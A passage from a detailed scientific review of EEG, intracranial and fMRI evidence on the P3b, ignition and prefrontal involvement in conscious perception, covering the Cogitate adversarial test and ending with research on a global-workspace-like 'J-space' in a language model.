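The visual awareness negativity may reflect attention to an object rather than consciousness itself, because the questions after the first phase made people attend to the square as well as see it. The wave was also larger when the square became relevant, as one would expect of attention. Pitts and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and thought even the wave's name might be premature. This uncertainty does not affect the case against the P3b, which rests on the second phase, when people saw the square but produced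 no detectable P3b.

Shafto and Pitts (2015) obtained the same result with drawings of faces. In a February 2026 lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene also lists replications by Schelonka and colleagues (2017), Harris, Dux and Mattingley (2020), and Schlossmacher and colleagues (2020 and 2021).

### Could the averages have hidden a P3b?

Dehaene and Changeux had warned in 2011 that people may fail to perceive a clearly visible stimulus if they are not attending to it. In the second phase, people might have seen the square only occasionally, so that averaging over all trials diluted the P3b. This has some support, since only 7 of the 32 participants estimated that they had seen the square more than 100 times. However, Dehaene cites reports across these experiments that people saw the stimulus on 50 to 100% of second-phase trials.

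If people had noticed half the squares, and each of these had evoked as large a P3 as in the third phase, the average would have been 1.5 to 2 µV. It was 0.23 µV in one group and 0.34 µV in the other, so missing half the squares cannot explain why the average was so low. A much smaller P3b on each trial could still have gone undetected.

Pitts and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 20 new participants, to make the irrelevant shapes harder to miss. They removed the ring, showed people examples in advance, and presented rectangles by themselves in the area people were attending to. Participants looked either for rectangles of a particular orientation or for a particular number of red patches. When the rectangles were relevant, they evoked a P3 that was 4.4 µV larger than the one random patterns evoked. When only the red patches mattered, the difference was 0.1 µV. Questionnaires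 confirmed that all 20 had seen the irrelevant rectangles.

In a third experiment, another 20 people looked for a particular shape, such as an upright ellipse, among others that were equally easy to see. The P3 averaged 10.5 µV for the target, 4.5 µV for the same shape turned on its side, and 3.1 µV for a different shape. It was larger the more closely a shape resembled the target, which is hard to explain if the wave simply marks seeing.

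Another possible defence is that the main task delayed awareness of the square by a different amount on each trial, spreading out the P3b so much that it disappeared from the average. Some delay is likely, since the visual awareness negativity came about 80 ms later in the second phase than in the third. But no P3b appeared even over a 600 ms window. The analysis also left out trials with a dim disc, so the main task required little of people in the trials analysed. Dehaene considers this explanation unlikely too.

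The best answer to both objections is to sort individual trials into seen and unseen, but to question participants only after the brain response of interest has passed. Dehaene describes a then-unpublished experiment of this kind by the Cogitate consortium, a group that tests rival theories of consciousness. Faces or objects appeared while people played a difficult video game. On rare trials, the players answered a probe 500 ms after the picture about whether they had seen it. The visual awareness negativity began at about 200 ms, but the P3b came only after the probe.

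### Masking without report

The three-phase experiments all used distraction to make people miss a stimulus. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014) used masking instead in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*. They showed eighteen people shapes and coloured lines for either 16 ms, too short to notice, or 300 ms, long enough to see easily. The task concerned the shapes in some blocks and the colours in others. Visible shapes evoked a P3b of 7.7 µV when they were relevant and no reliable P3b when they were not, while the visual awareness negativity appeared in both cases. Visible colours, however, still evoked a P3b of 1.7 µV when they were irrelevant, about a fifth of its size when they were relevant.

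With only two durations, this experiment could not show whether any wave jumped at the threshold of awareness. Michael Cohen, Pitts and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Cerebral Cortex* in 2024. Like Del Cul and colleagues in 2007, they varied the delay between a stimulus and its mask. The stimulus was a face, and the five delays ranged from 17 to 83 ms. People never saw the face at the two shortest delays, saw it about half the time at the middle one, and always saw it at the two longest. In some blocks they reported whether they had seen a face, and in others they ignored the faces and watched for a rare green circle.

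Early visual responses grew steadily with the delay, in much the same way whether or not people had to report the faces. When people reported, the P3b behaved as it had in 2007, but it vanished when they did not. Another wave, the N2, which occurred between about 200 and 300 ms, jumped at the threshold of awareness even without report.

This almost reverses the 2007 result, in which the N2 failed both of Del Cul and colleagues' tests and only the P3 passed. The two experiments may not have measured the same N2. The 2007 wave peaked at 227 ms and came from visual areas, while Cohen and colleagues' wave came slightly later and appeared over the front and middle of the head. The results differ less in timing than in the names of the waves, because the sudden rise in 2007 had already begun between 270 and 300 ms. Del Cul and colleagues counted that rise as the start of the P3.

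When people did not report what they saw, Cohen's team could apply only one of the two 2007 tests, because they could not divide the trials at the middle delay into seen and unseen. The conclusion therefore rests on how the N2 grew with the delay, and on the assumption that the faces were about as visible when people ignored them as when they reported them.

### A P3b without awareness

A signature can also fail by appearing when the person has seen nothing. In 2015 Brian Silverstein and colleagues presented frequent and rare stimuli so briefly that participants could not detect them. A rare stimulus normally evokes a P3b when people notice it. The undetected rare stimuli evoked one too, followed by later slow activity.

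The masking experiment by Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard had a similarly surprising result. Coloured lines shown for 16 ms evoked a P3b of 1.3 µV when colour was relevant to the task, and none when it was not. The team had excluded five people who detected at least one of these colours in a test afterwards, leaving 18 participants. Pitts and colleagues still warned that some participants might have glimpsed a colour during the recording, when they were doing a harder task. This is hard to rule out, because asking about every trial would bring back the problem of report. Workspace theorists could treat the wave as a failed ignition, as with Del Cul's unseen digits.

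By 2016 Koch had concluded that the P3b was not a marker of consciousness, and part of the evidence against it came from patients. In the five-tone test described in Dehaene's book, the late response did not distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients. Most clearly conscious patients with brain damage lacked a P3b, and one study detected it in only 14% of minimally conscious patients. A more sensitive analysis of activity patterns across the whole scalp found a P3b-like response more often, but it also found this response in 40% of comatose patients who had been sedated and cooled.

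### What Dehaene conceded in 2026

In his February 2026 lecture, Dehaene says that Aru and colleagues were "completely right" that reporting adds brain processes that experience does not need. He accepts that the P3b is "not a universal signature of conscious ignition". He now separates minimal conscious access, in which a person becomes aware of something, from conscious processing, in which the person goes on to do something with it. The P3b marks conscious processing and can disappear when there is little of it, for instance because a stimulus is familiar, repeated or irrelevant.

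Dehaene still considers the P3b useful for finding signs of consciousness in unresponsive patients. The distinction helps to explain why the test misses so many conscious patients, but it does not address false positives. Doctors can trust a positive result only if the P3b rarely occurs without consciousness, so Silverstein's result and the responses in comatose patients are a bigger problem for this use than anything Pitts found.

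Dehaene still defends ignition. He argues that Cohen's N2, which he equates with the visual awareness negativity, shows the sudden jump that the workspace theory predicts, and that other late, briefly stable activity survives when the P3b is absent. Pitts and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2014 that the visual awareness negativity might reflect access to the workspace, because people in the second phase had to remember the square to report it afterwards. But moving ignition to between 200 and 300 ms weakens an earlier argument for the workspace. In 2007 Del Cul and colleagues had argued against theories that place experience in the visual cortex, partly because activity at that stage did not follow awareness. If it does, timing no longer favours the workspace, and the dispute depends on whether the jump involves the prefrontal cortex when people have nothing to report.

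## 2018 to 2026: tests of ignition and of prefrontal activity

The N2 that still appeared without report in the 2024 masking experiment was an average over many trials, so, like the P3 in 2007, it could not show whether activity jumps on a single trial. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) had already tried a better test in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, using the differences between trials that averaging removes.

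### Variability between trials

Suppose that a faint sound leaves the brain in one of two states, with low or high activity, and that the mean activity of the two states differs by $d$. If the sound triggers the high state with probability $p$, and activity within each state has variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance across trials is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\sigma^2+p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

The second term is close to 0 when the sound is too faint to hear, because $p$ is close to 0, and when it is loud, because $p$ is close to 1. The term is largest at $p=1/2$, where it equals $d^2/4$, so if the two states lie $2\sigma$ apart, the variance doubles at the threshold. A graded response has no second term. Its mean may follow an S-shaped curve, but its variance stays constant or changes steadily as the sound gets louder.

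This contrast assumes that the random variation arises after the stage that makes the curve steep. If the variation arises earlier, a steep but continuous response will magnify it most near the threshold and also produce a peak in variance. Such a peak is therefore good evidence for two states, but not proof.

Twenty people heard the French vowels "a" and "e" in continuous noise, at five levels of loudness, while the team recorded their EEG. In an active session, they identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds but had no task involving them. Between sounds, they answered quiz questions or clicked when a green circle appeared.

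To measure the response on single trials, the team trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell two kinds of recording apart, on trials with the loudest vowel and trials with noise alone. The classifier then scored each remaining trial by how closely it resembled the response to a clear vowel. In the active session, until about 200 ms after the vowel, the variability of these scores stayed flat or rose slightly as loudness increased. After that, variability was greatest for vowels near the hearing threshold. A formal comparison favoured the two-state model over a graded one for most of the period from 250 to 700 ms.

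Two other results support the two-state model. On trials where people said they had not heard the vowel, activity stayed close to its level for noise alone, however loud the vowel was. A graded response would have grown with loudness on these trials too. The model also predicted well from the EEG whether people would report hearing a vowel, even though the team had fitted it without using any reports.

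In the passive session, the P3-like wave disappeared, but other late activity, with a different distribution over the scalp, lasted until about 700 ms. After 300 ms, the variability of this activity again peaked at intermediate loudness, though at slightly louder levels than before, as one would expect of people who are not listening for the sounds. This is the best evidence that ignition can occur without a P3b or a task.

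The team also occasionally asked people in the passive session what was on their mind, and 19% of the answers were "the sound". Activity between 250 and 700 ms after the preceding vowel predicted these answers. However, the analysis combined all levels of loudness, and louder sounds were more often on people's minds, so loudness may partly explain why the activity predicted the answers.

Sergent and colleagues proposed a change to the workspace theory. They suggested that without a task, information enters a "global playground", a broad network that shares and maintains it for several hundred milliseconds for no particular purpose. In their proposal, a task adds decision-making areas and turns the playground into a workspace. They were less sure how broad the playground is. Their source model placed late activity in temporal, parietal and lower frontal areas in both sessions, but they could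 not rule out that the frontal signal had spilled over from the temporal lobes. In that case, passive listening may have evoked only local activity near the auditory cortex. A local jump would fit theories that place experience in sensory areas as well as it fits Dehaene's.

### Stable activity without a P3b

The workspace theory also predicts that ignition produces metastable activity, a pattern that holds steady for a few hundred milliseconds and then gives way to another. To test this, researchers train a classifier on the recordings from one moment and apply it to other moments. The classifier keeps working for as long as the pattern holds, which is only briefly if the activity keeps changing.

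In 2026 Hutchinson, Dehaene, Slagter and Pitts applied this method to older recordings from the three-phase design. According to Dehaene, they found a series of metastable patterns after 200 ms whenever people were aware of the stimulus. These patterns appeared even in the second phase, when people saw the stimulus but did not need it for their task and produced no P3b. The result held in all three reanalysed experiments.

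In the 2024 masking experiment with faces, by contrast, the classifiers generalised across time only when people had to report. The two designs make people miss a stimulus in different ways, which may affect the results. Dehaene accepts that the difference between the first and second phases may partly reflect stronger processing before awareness, or active suppression of a distracting pattern. Metastable activity without report is therefore a less secure finding than the variance peak.

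*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* describes the late activity in the Cogitate consortium's video-game experiment in more detail. On trials with a report, a second stage followed the visual awareness negativity and lasted from 320 to 550 ms, with a negative wave over the front and middle of the head and a positive wave at the back. The researchers trained a classifier on these trials and used it to sort the other two-thirds, which had no report, into seen and unseen. Both stages appeared again, without a P3b. This sorting is partly circular, because the classifier labels trials as "seen" when they resemble reported ones, so those trials are likely to show some of the same waves.

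### Prefrontal activity without report

These scalp recordings cannot establish whether the prefrontal cortex takes part. In 2018 Bram van Vugt, Pieter Roelfsema, Dehaene and colleagues recorded directly from the brains of monkeys that used eye movements to report faint spots of light. Spots that the monkeys reported evoked strong, lasting prefrontal activity, while signals from missed spots tended to fade on the way to the prefrontal cortex.

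In 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues tested monkeys without requiring them to report what they saw. They used binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and perception alternates between them, and inferred from reflexive eye movements whether a monkey was seeing upward or downward motion. Dehaene notes that prefrontal neurons tuned to one direction switched on and off as perception changed. This makes it unlikely that such activity comes only from preparing a response, though the monkeys may still have noticed and attended to each change.

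Results in people depend on the method. In *Decoding perceptual awareness across the brain with a no-report fMRI masking paradigm*, Hatamimajoumerd, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2022) found that visible stimuli no longer raised overall frontal activity when people did not report them. But a classifier could still distinguish visible from invisible stimuli by the pattern of frontal activity. A weak or sparse code could produce such a pattern without raising overall activity. *Posterior but not frontal neural signatures of subjective visibility* (2026) describes an EEG experiment in which researchers trained classifiers on the location of gratings that people did not have to report, then applied them to masked gratings that people had rated for visibility. Visibility affected the location code at the back of the head but not at the front. However, location is only one feature of a grating, and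 EEG could easily miss a fine-grained frontal code.

In 2009 Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues tested 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. To see a digit, the patients needed a longer delay between the digit and its mask than healthy people did. Even when they named the digits as well as healthy people did, they reported seeing them less often. Dehaene concludes that the prefrontal cortex plays a causal role in conscious access. But the patients could still see digits when the delay was long enough, and their damage was on one side only. The experiment therefore shows that this region contributes to seeing, but not that seeing requires it.

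### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test of prefrontal involvement came from the Cogitate consortium, which brought together supporters of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory, a rival theory from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi's theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters expect that network to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. Both sides agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

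Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the brain. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each from one of three angles and for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two particular targets, either a face and an object or a letter and a letter-like shape. The other two categories were irrelevant to the task in that block, and the viewing angle was always irrelevant.

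| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain encodes the picture | Prefrontal cortex encodes it whatever the task | Posterior cortex encodes it, and prefrontal activity adds no information | Both regions encoded category, but only posterior cortex clearly encoded viewing angle; prefrontal activity added no information |
| How activity unfolds | Brief prefrontal responses when the picture appears and when it disappears | Posterior activity lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared; some posterior sites stayed active throughout |
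| Which areas are coupled | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly | Early and later visual areas, throughout | The planned measure supported neither; a second measure found mostly brief coupling |

The electrodes inside the brain gave the clearest results. The team trained classifiers to tell faces from objects using recordings made when the pictures were irrelevant to the participants' task, then tested them on recordings made when the pictures were relevant. This meant the classifiers could not succeed merely by detecting the task. Accuracy was over 95% in posterior areas and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% by chance. Prefrontal accuracy stayed above chance for only about 200 to 400 ms, however long the picture was shown.

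Recordings from the same electrodes showed no evidence that the prefrontal cortex encoded viewing angle, or which particular face or object people saw. For the angle of a face, the statistics supported the absence of this information in the recordings, which is a stronger result than failing to detect it. With MEG, prefrontal decoding was 35% accurate, where chance was 33%, and even this small effect may have leaked in from areas further back.

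Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared. The planned test found none that responded both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. A later exploratory analysis found one, but it responded earlier than the theory predicted. The method could detect this pattern, since it found ten such electrodes in visual areas.

The experiment also tested the fourth signature in Dehaene's book, long-distance synchrony. The consortium had planned to measure phase synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces or objects. With electrodes inside the brain, it found no synchrony specific to either category in the predicted window. With MEG, any synchrony was early, slow and mostly explained by both areas responding to the same picture. An exploratory analysis of whether the strength of the signals rose and fell together found brief coupling in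 the gamma band, at the time the workspace theory predicted. This supports communication between the areas, but it is not the phase synchrony that Gaillard and colleagues had reported.

Integrated information theory also had serious problems. Only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes in posterior areas stayed active for as long as a face was shown, and the lasting synchrony that the theory predicted among visual areas did not appear. Ferrante and colleagues considered the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to the theory.

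### Did people see the pictures the whole time?

Ferrante and colleagues considered the missing response at the end of the picture the greatest challenge to the workspace theory. When a blank screen replaces a face, the content of experience changes, so the workspace should respond. Weak signals are an unlikely explanation, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared. Because information about angle and identity was also missing, the consortium asked whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences or only abstract content such as categories.

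Dehaene reads the results as largely favourable. The prefrontal cortex carried information about the picture for a short, fixed time even when the picture was irrelevant, as ignition predicts. He thinks the recordings were too coarse to pick up angle and identity. In support, he cites a 2022 experiment in which Joachim Bellet and colleagues could tell from groups of prefrontal neurons which of 10 to 15 pictures a monkey was viewing, even when the pictures came in a rapid stream and required no response. This defence is reasonable, because neurons that prefer different angles could lie so close together that one electrode averages their signals, but the prediction about angle and identity remains unconfirmed in people.

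Dehaene replies that the response at the end may be missing because people stopped being aware of the picture before it left the screen. He thinks they probably noticed it, since they remembered the pictures afterwards, and then turned to other thoughts without attending to its disappearance. He also says that a response at the end was never a core prediction and would depend on attention. The published plan for the experiment, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), included the condition "if this offset is consciously detected", so he did not invent this qualification after seeing the data.

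But Dehaene's reply changes the theory's account of the experiment. Under the predictions, a person could go on experiencing the picture between two brief updates, while the brain stored it without continuous activity. According to the reply, the experience may have been as short as the prefrontal response. The theory could then explain almost any duration of prefrontal activity, unless researchers can independently determine when people are aware of a picture.

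He also points out that visual neurons respond to pictures even under general anaesthesia, so lasting activity in visual areas does not particularly support integrated information theory. He adds that the experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious activity, because everyone could see all the pictures. The same limitation applies to the brief prefrontal response that he counts as ignition.

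### Timing awareness with a second task

Alex Lepauvre, Melloni, Dehaene and a colleague tried to provide an independent measure in 2026. They used the psychological refractory period, the delay in responding to a second stimulus while the mind is still busy with a first. If a picture occupies the workspace, people should respond more slowly to a sound played at the same time. The delay can therefore indicate when the picture engages central processing, without anyone reporting the picture.

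In the two experiments of *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, the appearance of a picture reliably slowed responses to a sound, even when the picture was irrelevant and required no response. This delay did not depend on how long the picture stayed on the screen, but it lasted longer when the picture was relevant. The disappearance of a picture had a much weaker and less consistent effect, which Dehaene suggests may come from expectation. The researchers also reanalyzed the Cogitate recordings from inside the brain and found that prefrontal activity, like the delay, lasted longer for relevant pictures, as measured by how long it distinguished faces from objects.

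These results give Dehaene's reply some independent support, because the behaviour also suggests a short period of central processing. But they may not measure experience. The delay shows that the picture competes with the sound for a limited resource, and losing access to that resource means ceasing to be conscious of the picture only on the workspace theory. On a theory like Block's or Lamme's, people could go on seeing the picture after it stopped interfering with the sound.

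The philosopher Francis Fallon and Pitts, both members of the consortium, question the assumption behind the original predictions more generally. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they blame the field's impasse partly on the belief that waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations, and suggest that experience may have a more uneven rhythm. A March 2026 lecture by Dehaene offers an answer to the obvious objection that a picture seems to last while we look at it. He argues that the brain represents time as it represents any other property, so a brief episode of activity could represent a picture as lasting for a second, just as a representation of red does not have to be red. If so, comparing how long a response lasts with how long the picture was on the screen is not enough to show whether the response matches experience.

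Recordings from single neurons may settle the narrower question of what the prefrontal cortex encodes. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

### Ignition in a language model

Researchers have also begun to look for ignition in machines. In 2026 Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a "J-space" in its language model Claude, a small set of internal patterns that the model can express in words and use flexibly in reasoning. In a July commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) noted many parallels with the human workspace but wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They proposed showing a model images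 of gradually increasing contrast, to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At the threshold, repeated runs should split into two groups, much like Sergent's trials. They also suggested asking the model to hold two concepts in mind at once, to look for interference. Anthropic's team then added two related analyses. When the evidence was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation in an all-or-none way. Holding a concept in mind during arithmetic moderately worsened the model's performance. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limits resemble people's. Choosing between two interpretations is different from detecting a faint stimulus, so these analyses do not replace the contrast experiment.
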